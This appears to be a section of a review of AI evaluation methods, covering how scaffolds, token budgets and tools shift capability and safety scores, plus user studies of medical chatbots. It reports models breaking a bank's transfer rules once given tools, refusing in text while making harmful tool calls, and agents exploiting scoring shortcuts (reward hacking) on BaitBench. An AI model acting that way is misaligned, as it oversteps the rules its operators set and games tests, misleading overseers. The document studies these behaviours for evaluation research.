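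METR also read transcripts of tasks where the company scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, did much worse than its own. Some of those failures were correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them. METR warns that its versions of both company scaffolds still had minor flaws and that a GPT-5 variant trained for Codex might do better in Codex. The results make a large advantage for the company scaffolds unlikely, but they do not prove that the scaffolds are equally good.

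*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode have no such limit and add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Across the three scaffolds, GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6 and 96.6 per cent and Kimi K3 between 96.0 and 97.7. Scores for the third model, Inkling, varied more, from 84.1 per cent in Pi to 91.6 in OpenCode.

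Dan and colleagues then divided the variation in whether an attempt succeeded by source. The task accounted for 32 per cent, the model for 2.7 per cent and the scaffold for 0.3 per cent. The remaining 65 per cent was variation from run to run on particular tasks.

Averaged across the three models, scores are 95.2 per cent in OpenCode, 94.3 in mini-swe-agent and 92.2 in Pi. These differences account for only 0.3 per cent of the variation between thousands of individual successes and failures, but a three-point gap can still matter on a leaderboard. Five of the 11 systems in Dan and colleagues' main results are within 2.6 points of each other.

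High scores also leave little room for a scaffold to make a difference. On a harder subset of 51 tasks, Inkling solved 21 (41 per cent) in Pi and 32 (63 per cent) in OpenCode. GLM-5.3's score still hardly changed, with 43 or 44 tasks solved in every scaffold. An evaluator who saw only GLM-5.3's results would have missed how much the choice of scaffold matters for Inkling.

The scaffold affected Kimi K3's cost more than its accuracy. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold. A company might reasonably ignore the scaffold when judging whether Kimi K3 can do the work, but not when estimating what the tokens will cost.

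### Why the studies disagree

One explanation for these mixed results is that the choice of scaffold has a large effect when one scaffold lacks an essential tool, and a small effect when every scaffold gives the model a working command line or another way to run code. The table shows how well this explanation fits the comparisons for which it gives a clear prediction.

| Comparison | Can the model run code in every scaffold? | Largest gap for one model | Does the explanation fit? |
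|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and Naptime, one attempt | No | 69 points | Yes |
| METR's scaffolds and the companies' own | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 | Yes | 1.7 points | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, Inkling | Yes | 7.5 points | No |
| GAIA | Yes | 28 points | No |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini on HAL | Yes | Nearly 48 points | No |

This explanation fits the results for Naptime, METR and two of the models on SWE-Bench Pro V2, but it doesn't fully account for the others. In the GAIA experiment, all three scaffolds had a command line, but only the two planning scaffolds had a web search tool. ReAct had a web browser instead. Since GAIA questions often depend on finding information online, search may have mattered more than the command line. Starace therefore warns that comparisons with ReAct mix the effects of tools and planning.

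Tools do not explain all the differences in GAIA scores either. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86 per cent on the harder questions when it planned everything first and 75 per cent with the planner, actor and rater. Haiku scored only 23 per cent on the easier questions when it planned everything first, clearly below its results in the other two scaffolds. GPT-5.5 scored between 84 and 85 per cent on the easier questions in both planning scaffolds.

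The HAL gaps are even harder to attribute to a missing tool. The generalist scaffold makes the model write Python code for every action, while SWE-Agent has an interface designed for software work. A model can act in both, but one may be much harder for it to use. Gundlach and colleagues could not determine which parts of a scaffold caused the gaps, because their data do not separate tools from memory, prompts and other components.

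A better explanation is that the gap is large when one scaffold makes a necessary step difficult or impossible for that particular model. This fits every row in the table, but explanations are easy to fit to known results. To test it properly, researchers would have to predict the gap before anyone ran the scaffolds, and change one feature at a time.

Zhang and colleagues tested models on 100 programming tasks in the same execution environment, comparing a minimal harness with two that added support in stages. The first stage included shorter context and retries after failed tool calls. The second included checks on the model's work and a way to return to an earlier state. From the minimal harness to the fullest one, GLM-5.1 gained 13 points, while GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 each gained 8.5. Extra support can therefore help even when no basic tool is missing. Because each stage changed several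 features together, the scores alone cannot show how much any one of them contributed.

In that experiment, the variance between harnesses was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. In Dan and colleagues' study, the model explained about nine times as much variance as the scaffold. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies compared different kinds of models and scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models with similar scores and harnesses with very different amounts of support. Dan and colleagues compared three complete scaffolds and included Inkling, a noticeably weaker model. Without Inkling, the average scores of their two remaining models differ by 0.9 points and those of the three scaffolds by up to 0.8, so the gap between the model's effect and the scaffold's almost disappears.

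How much a scaffold appears to help can also depend on the scaffold it is compared with. Opus 4.5's 9.5-point gain from Claude Code was over SWE-bench Pro's standard scaffold, and Gundlach and colleagues found exceptionally high performance for Claude models in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, where the alternatives included HAL's generalist scaffold. METR found that Claude Code had no advantage over ReAct for Opus 4.5. The tasks also differed, so the baseline may not fully explain the different results. Still, any figure for how much Claude Code helps needs to name the scaffold it replaced.

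A scaffold can help so much that it hides differences between models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues describe this problem in ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service and cleans them. The usual scaffold retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the result itself. On one task, seven models produced identical submissions. When the models had to do these jobs themselves, four still submitted perfect records, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero.

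The usual ComtradeBench scaffold suits a company that wants clean records and will ship the same software, but it is a poor choice for comparing models. For a claim about maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so the evaluator should rerun the winning combination before reporting a result. Agreement between scaffolds is reassuring only if they differ in a feature that could matter. For example, two bare prompts could both have given GPT-4 Turbo a score near zero on the buffer overflow tasks, because neither would have let it try an input.

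### Attempts, steps and tokens

More computing time can raise a score without any change to the tools, but the gain depends on how well the model can use it. If a model had the same chance p of solving every task, and each attempt were independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 on the corrected memory corruption tasks with one attempt in Naptime. For ten attempts, the formula gives 0.98, but the model scored 0.51.

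The formula fails because tasks differ in difficulty. A model may solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and extra attempts add little on either kind. An evaluator cannot tell from a single-attempt score how much extra attempts would add, and so has to run them.

Tools can also change how much extra attempts help. With the original prompt and the crash detector, GPT-4 Turbo's score on those tasks stayed at 0.32 between ten and 20 attempts, while in Naptime it rose from 0.51 to 0.55. On the uncorrected tasks, Glazunov and Brand found that Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.53 at 20 attempts to 0.67 at 40. Raising the limit on each attempt from 16 steps to 32 increased Gemini 1.5 Pro's score at 20 attempts from about 0.6 to 0.76. Scores that were still rising with the budget don't show the most the models could do.

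Whether to score the best of 20 attempts depends on the claim. That score suits a claim about what an attacker could do, because an attacker can see when a program crashes and needs only one success. The user of a tax assistant usually gets one answer and would have no easy way to pick the correct one out of 20, so a claim about how often the assistant is right should use one attempt per question.

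METR used a different method to check whether extra tokens would still help. It recalculated each agent's score at smaller budgets, counting any run that hadn't finished within the budget as a failure. If the score levels off well before the full budget, a larger one probably won't help much. The score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR tested it again with 32 million. The rising score was a good reason to run that test, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

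Some token budgets are too small for a model to finish the task. One ComtradeBench task required the model to write out 750 records at about 54 tokens each, or roughly 40,000 in total. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues allowed some models 6,000 output tokens and others 12,000, enough for at most 15 or 30 per cent of the records. All six models scored below 0.13. The researchers recognised that the limit made the task unfair and left the task out of their main results. A reader who saw only the scores might have concluded that none of the models could clean a large table.

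Time limits can lower scores less than the number of timed-out runs suggests. Dan and colleagues gave each agent 50 minutes per task in their main tests and graded whatever it had produced by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of its 642 runs, but 65 of those 78 still passed. In their scaffold comparison, the median failed run had 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful one, so a long run was often a sign that the model was stuck. The token counts do not show how many of the failed runs would have succeeded with more time.

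A token budget can also create a difference in scores between scaffolds. Dan and colleagues set no cap on total tokens in that comparison, so Kimi K3 could reach similar scores in mini-swe-agent and Pi even though it used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent. With a cap of 2 million tokens per task, mini-swe-agent would probably have scored lower than Pi. An evaluator who expects a product to run on a tight budget should test the scaffolds at that budget, even if their scores are nearly equal without one.

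## How scaffolds and tools change measured safety

Scaffolds and tools can also change a model's score on a safety test. Developers usually report safety scores from single prompts sent straight to the model, although many customers will use the model inside a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether such scores hold inside a scaffold. On average, two common scaffolds hardly changed the scores and a third lowered them by 7.3 percentage points. These averages combine much larger increases and decreases.

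### Three scaffolds and four benchmarks

Gringras gave six models the same questions directly and through each of three scaffolds. The models were the February 2026 versions of Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2. He publicly registered his hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, which made it harder for him to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. In the October 2026 version of the study, he analyses 60,112 of the 62,808 responses he collected. Most of the excluded responses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had answered one benchmark in place of Gemini 3 Pro.

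The questions came from four sources:

- BBQ has 800 questions about short passages that mention people from different social groups. Half the passages do not contain the answer, and the unbiased choice is then "unknown".
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy benchmark has 500 questions in which a user with strong views asks for the model's opinion. The safe answer is the one that does not simply agree with the user.
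- XSTest and OR-Bench together supply 500 requests. The model should answer 375 harmless ones, many of which sound harmful, and refuse 125 harmful ones.

On BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy benchmark, the model picks a lettered option and a program reads the letter. On XSTest and OR-Bench, another language model judges whether the reply to each request is a refusal.

With direct prompting, the model receives each question in a single call. The ReAct scaffold adds a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool that searches only the prompt, and it allows up to five rounds of reasoning and tool use. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model checks the answer for danger, bias, sycophancy and factual errors, and the first copy may then revise it once.

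In the map-reduce scaffold, the model first splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls to the same model, called workers, each answer one sub-question without being given the original question. A final call, the reducer, receives the original question and the workers' answers and picks an option.

### Small averages can hide large changes

Models gave safe answers 75.9 per cent of the time with direct prompting, 75.1 per cent with ReAct, 75.0 per cent with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6 per cent with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance that differences of less than 2 percentage points were too small to matter for a deployment decision. On average, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each differed from direct prompting by less than that.

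The ReAct result provides little evidence about agents that use tools heavily. The scaffold called the model again only after a tool call, and the model used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. In the other runs, ReAct amounted to a single prompt with different instructions.

The multi-agent scaffold's gains on one benchmark offset its losses on another. Accuracy rose from 83.5 to 87.6 per cent on TruthfulQA but fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent on the BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer. When Gringras tested each benchmark separately, this scaffold met the 2-point standard only on XSTest and OR-Bench. A company that wants an assistant to answer questions about documents would care far more about the 17-point loss than about the average.

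Another experiment suggests the wording of the review causes some of this. Gringras ran 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions through chains of four calls that differed only in how forcefully they told the model to check for bias or misconceptions. The mildest wording changed each model's BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points. The most forceful wording lowered it for all six models, including by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. When the passage gave the answer, the share of "unknown" replies rose from 9.4 to 31.6 per cent. A forceful check for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by between 0.4 and 18.7 points. Gringras presents these results as descriptive because he did not run the statistical tests he had registered.

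Map-reduce also had different effects on different benchmarks. It lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points and caused about one extra failure for every 12 BBQ questions. It hardly changed the average sycophancy score and raised the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4 points. The 7.3-point loss therefore depends on how many questions each benchmark contributes. If the four benchmarks counted equally, the loss would be about 5 points.

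Even the 8.4-point gain is not clearly an improvement in safety. Three quarters of the XSTest and OR-Bench requests are harmless, so the score depends mostly on how often a model answers them. A system can therefore score higher on this benchmark while helping with more harmful requests. Compared with direct prompting, map-reduce lowered the share of harmless requests that GPT-5.2 refused from 57.1 to 37.1 per cent, but it also lowered the share of harmful requests that Llama 4 refused from 94.4 to 83.2 per cent.

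### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Gringras logged the input to each call in 150 map-reduce runs with three of the models. The lettered options, or text that looked like them, appeared in 75 of the questions given to the splitting step but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. A worker handling part of a BBQ question might therefore name a person without seeing "unknown" as an option. On questions whose passage does not contain the answer, DeepSeek's rate of biased choices rose from 2.7 to 28.9 per cent.

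To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to the workers. He used 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ questions and left out Gemini.

| Model | Safe answers out of 200: direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

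Restoring the options recovered 91 per cent of the loss for Opus, 40 to 66 per cent for DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2, and none of it for Llama 4. The new prompt also told workers to consider the options, so that instruction may explain some of the recovery.

Longer reasoning does not seem to be why map-reduce lowers scores. When Gringras told five models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. On the same 200 questions, map-reduce lowered their scores by 5.5 to 30 points.

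A small comparison with LangChain, a software framework for building agents, also suggests that losing information lowers scores. In LangChain's version of map-reduce, the workers see the original question as well as their own part of it. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 4 points with that version and 28 with Gringras's. Listing what each worker can see is therefore more useful than listing "map-reduce" itself.

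### Multiple choice and open answers

The lost options led Gringras to test how much the answer format alone affects a safety score. He gave five models the same 220 questions in two forms, one with lettered options and one that asked for an answer in the model's own words. Every call included the full question.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
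| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed the three safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, more than ReAct or the multi-agent scaffold changed the overall average. But a program read the letter in multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The score differences could come from the models' answers, the judge or both, so they do not show that a model becomes less biased when it writes freely.

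Open answers scored lower on MMLU, so the judge was not lenient on everything. But it followed separate instructions for each benchmark, and some could have been easier to satisfy than others. Another language model rechecked 30 open BBQ answers and found no case where the judge had been too lenient. Gringras acknowledges that having people rescore the answers without knowing the original scores would be a stronger check.

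Question format can appear to change which model is safer. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 beat Opus by 57.1 to 42.1 per cent in multiple choice, but Opus won by 75.0 to 60.0 per cent with open answers. This reversal rests on only 70 questions. The choice of questions may have contributed as much as the format, since Opus led by 49.0 to 42.5 per cent on the main study's 500 multiple-choice questions with direct prompting.

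These results also show that the change from multiple choice to open answers cannot fully explain the lower BBQ score under map-reduce. Removing the options from a complete question raised the score. Map-reduce workers also lacked the options, but they saw only part of the question, and the reducer then had to turn their partial answers into a letter. Gringras concludes that his experiments cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of splitting the reasoning.

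Errors in evaluation code can look like effects of a scaffold. Gringras found a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks on factual questions. The scoring code looked for a single capital letter, so in longer replies it read the pronoun "I" as the chosen answer. Correcting this reduced the gap to 15 points. Another error left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model ever chose "unknown", and the frameworks seemed to make the models far more biased. Gringras found both errors by reading the prompts and replies.

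### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by 0.4 points, but it changed the scores of Opus and Llama 4 by more than 15 points each. The table gives the share of answers that did not simply agree with the user. It omits Gemini because Gringras excluded its answers to these questions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
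| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

A developer who saw only the average would conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy. But a deployed map-reduce system using Opus would agree with users much more often than the direct test suggested, and one using Llama 4 would agree less often.

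One possible reason is that the models differed in how much of the user's description they copied into the sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for about half of the items, and Llama 4 for about a quarter. When Opus included such details, 18.7 per cent of its final answers resisted the user's view, compared with 46.0 per cent when it did not. Gringras had not planned this analysis, and it cannot establish a cause, because the questions that led Opus to mention politics may have been the ones on which it was most likely to agree with the user anyway.

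Map-reduce also narrowed the range of the models' scores, from 38 points with direct prompting to 16 points. That would happen if the sub-questions and partial answers influenced the final choice enough to reduce the effect of each model's usual tendency. It would also explain why the model with the highest score fell furthest and the one with the lowest rose most, but Gringras did not test this explanation directly.

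### What limits the scaffold study

Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing, so the prompts and the rules for reading answers may suit Opus's style. He therefore repeated the main analysis without Opus. The loss from map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained statistically significant. The small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer significant.

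Gringras also argues that a strong advantage for Opus would have raised its scores in every scaffold, but its overall score fell by 15.5 points with map-reduce. This does not rule out an advantage that applied only to direct prompting, which would exaggerate the fall. Some of the fall also came from answers the software could not read. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Opus lost 14.7 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe and 10.7 if they are left out. Gringras wants another team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

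An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions, which could raise or lower Opus's score. The scaffolds were simple versions with no web search or other outside tools. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, so the results do not show how a scaffold affects a model's help with weapons or cyberattacks, or its tendency to deceive its developers.

### Giving the model something to do

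None of Gringras's scaffolds could take an action with consequences outside the conversation. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested what happens when a model can do what it is supposed to refuse. The paper simulated a bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger transfer to get round the limit.

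The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B on five types of request. In the chat-only condition, the models received the rules and a request but no tools, and the researchers recorded whether the reply gave advice that broke the rules. In the tool condition, the models received the same rules and requests, plus one tool for making transfers and another for writing to a log file. The researchers then counted both attempted and completed prohibited transfers.

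| Type of request | Llama, chat only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, chat only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with no added pressure | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Presents the transfer as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims administrative authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Claims an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

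In one example, a model without tools refused to transfer $2,000 because of the transfer limit. When it was given the transfer tool, it sent two payments of $1,000, which the rules also prohibited. An evaluator who saw only the refusal would have had no reason to expect this.

According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly without tools, but Mistral broke the rules in chat on three types of request. Its violation rates were the same with and without tools for the emergency requests and the baseline. Tools greatly increased violations in most comparisons.

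Yu and colleagues also ran the tool condition in two ways, one that blocked prohibited transfers and one that let them go through. For Llama's arithmetic requests, they report an attempt rate of 82 per cent and a completion rate of 41 per cent, and conclude that safeguards can hide many attempts. The general point is sound, because a blocked transfer leaves no missing money to notice. But the gap between the two rates may come from how the researchers counted. They report 100 runs for this comparison, 50 with blocking and 50 without. If Llama broke the rules in 41 runs of each kind, it behaved the same way in both, but combining the runs would give 82 violations out of 100, of which 41 were completed.

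These percentages don't estimate how often a bank's assistant would break the rules in ordinary use. Yu and colleagues designed the requests as stress tests and expect the rates to be higher than in routine use. They also tested each type of request equally often, whereas a real bank might almost never see some of them. If one request in 500 presented a prohibited transfer as an internal adjustment, Llama's 85 per cent failure rate on such requests would add 0.17 percentage points to the overall rate, which could still be unacceptable for a bank. The study also covers only one task and two models, both more than two years old.

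### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Comparisons of chat with tool use can also mistake inability for refusal. When a model without a transfer tool replies "I can't send money," it is describing its abilities, which isn't evidence that it would follow the rules if it had the tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the model declines because the action is harmful or prohibited, and puts replies that cite a missing ability in a separate category. Without that separation, a chat test can make a model look safer than it is.

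Newer experiments still find a gap between what models say and what they do. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which covers five models and 2,304 prompts, models refused unsafe requests in text but went ahead with them when they could call a tool. A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. In some cases, a model went ahead with as many as 66 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat.

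The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models. In four of the five, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Strengthening the signal again prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call rather than a safer one. The weaker signal therefore seems to be only part of the explanation.

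A model can refuse a request in writing and still make a harmful tool call in the same turn. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6 per cent of models' harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal. A test that checks only the text would count those turns as safe.

According to Gringras, a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar split after safety training. The paper studied reward hacking, which means gaming the score instead of doing the task. By his account, reward hacking can develop into much broader misbehaviour, and safety training based on human feedback did not prevent this when models moved from chat to agentic work. Safety tests that resembled chats failed to detect it.

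Safety training in chat sometimes carries over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* trained several models on written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data, and then tested them on different harmful requests. In three combinations of model and training method, the models made fewer harmful calls and still made the ordinary calls in the test. Other models changed in less useful ways. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for instance, stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests. The paper ran each combination only once and describes the experiment as a pilot, so it shows that transfer is possible but not how often to expect it.

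### Reward hacking in different coding scaffolds

Changing the scaffold made less difference in a test of agents that already had the tools to cheat. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents data and asked them to build a program that makes predictions from it. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but did not help on a hidden one. In one task, the same people or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up their past results instead of learning to predict new ones. The agents could ignore the shortcut and do the task honestly.

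Across seven agents, 57.1 per cent of the judgements classified a run as reward hacking. The rate was 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it recorded at least one, the rate was 46.8 per cent.

Most of these agents ran in their own companies' scaffolds or in OpenCode, so the scaffolds could have caused differences between them. Prasad and colleagues tested this by rerunning two models in OpenCode and matching each run with an earlier one on the same task. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 50.9 per cent in Codex to 58.0 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1 per cent in Claude Code to 67.0 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

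This is evidence against a very large scaffold effect, but it does not rule out a smaller one. After the researchers weighted each combination of task, data size and prompt equally, the plausible range for GPT-5.4 ran from a fall of 3.8 points to a rise of 13.2. The gap between the two models also shrank from 20 points in their own scaffolds to 9 in OpenCode. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the scaffold does not explain the differences between models, but they reran only two models, and the scaffold could still explain part of the differences.

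All three scaffolds let the agent read the data, write code and check its score, so the shortcut was available in each. For GPT-5.4, the instructions mattered more than the scaffold. Adding a rule against misleading shortcuts cut its shortcut rate from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent. Across all seven agents, the same rule lowered the rate by an average of only 6.2 percentage points, and four agents showed no significant change.

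A few runs can make a change in the instructions appear to stop cheating. In an earlier pilot on a different benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in two of three runs, and in none of three after the researchers told it to log its experiments. Agents still cheated in more than half of BaitBench runs, although every run includes a logging instruction.

### Which safety results transferred

The average score from direct prompting transferred to ReAct, and each of the six models stayed within 3 points of its direct score. But the models rarely used the tools, so this supports reusing a bare-model score only for similarly light scaffolds. The average also transferred to the multi-agent scaffold, but the scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA did not. Map-reduce changed both the average and the scores of most models. BaitBench compared two full coding scaffolds with each other, not a scaffold with a bare model,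 and the rate of reward hacking changed little for the two models tested.

Model rankings held up less well across scaffolds than average scores did. Among the five models that Gringras tested on all four benchmarks, Opus came first in every condition. Llama 4 moved from last place with direct prompting to second with map-reduce, while GPT-5.2 fell from second to fourth with either map-reduce or the multi-agent scaffold. A buyer choosing among models other than Opus could therefore choose differently depending on the scaffold, even when the scaffold's average effect is under 1 point.

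Refusals in chat were the least reliable guide to how models behaved with tools. A chat test can still support claims about what a model writes, but claims about what an agent does require a test in which the prohibited action is possible. In that test, the evaluator should count attempts as well as completed actions.

An evaluator who cannot repeat a whole benchmark in the final scaffold can at least log what reaches each model call. Gringras recommends checking that safety instructions and the structure of the task reach every worker. In his runs, words from the benchmark's instructions appeared in every worker's prompt but the answer options almost never did, so checking only the instructions would have missed the lost options. Logging can reveal that a scaffold has changed the question, before anyone relies on the score, but it cannot show whether a model follows what it receives.

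## How users change the result

Map-reduce lowered scores in Gringras's experiment partly because the workers never saw the answer options. People also lose information when they use a chatbot. Someone with a headache may not mention her stiff neck, and she may ignore the right answer when the chatbot gives it. A test that gives the model a complete question and scores the reply cannot detect either problem.

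### Medical advice with a person in between

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of loss in a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who becomes ill in everyday life, with causes ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario could point to. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

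Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that used whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service. Each participant chose an action for one or two scenarios and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no participant involved.

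| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the best action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

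The first loss of accuracy came before participants had to choose between the models' suggestions. The models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when they had the full scenario, but only 69 per cent of the time in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out some necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

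The models also made mistakes with the information they had. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. In another conversation, the model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

A larger loss occurred between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0 per cent of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. They did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

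Having a model did not help people on either measure. The control group chose the right action about as often as people using models did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the answers from people using models named a relevant condition, about 47 per cent of the control group's answers would have done so.

The scoring may exaggerate the fall from 95 per cent to under 34.5. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so longer answers had a better chance. Participants usually named one or two conditions, and a model answering alone may have named more. The choice of action avoids this problem because participants and models each pick one option out of five. On that measure, the models alone scored 56.3 per cent on average, about 12 points above the best group of participants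 using them, and the difference for Llama 3 was not statistically significant. This smaller gap is more relevant to whether a chatbot gets people to the right care.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether simpler tests would have predicted the participants' results. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60 per cent, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with those of people using the same models. In some scenarios, a model scored above 80 per cent on the related exam questions while people using it scored below 20 per cent. An exam question already contains the important facts and lists the possible answers, so it leaves out the stages where a user describes the problem and decides which suggestion to believe.

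For the second test, Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and consult one of the three models before answering the same two questions. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and chose the right action 57.3 per cent of the time. The first figure is well below the 95 per cent that the models scored alone, so the simulation captured some of the loss.

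The simulation was much worse at showing where the loss would happen. Scenarios in which more simulated patients named a relevant condition were not measurably easier for real participants. For choosing an action, a scenario that was 10 points easier for simulated patients was only about 2 to 3 points easier for real participants. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten of them chose the right action or none did.

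These results come from one simulator with one prompt, and a different simulator or prompt might predict people's behaviour more accurately. Anyone who proposes one should first compare it with real participants, because the method that failed here was adapted from the leading work at the time.

The experiment was also a simplified evaluation, because the participants were not ill. They received £2.25 each to imagine that they were, and they felt none of the fear or urgency of a real emergency. People may describe their own symptoms better than those in a written scenario, or they may panic and describe them worse. Another 101 people dropped out after joining one of the four groups, but the dropout rates were similar across groups, so this is unlikely to explain the results.

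All three models are now more than two years old, and data collection ended in October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms or make its most likely diagnosis easier to recognise. A developer who wants to claim that it helps the public needs to run the same test on it, with a control group, because a higher exam score would not show that it does.

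### Novices with eight weeks to learn

Bean's participants had only brief conversations with a model, and more practice might have helped them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer trial, which tested whether language models help novices complete practical laboratory work relevant to biosecurity. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that screen for unsafe content. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The trial then ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

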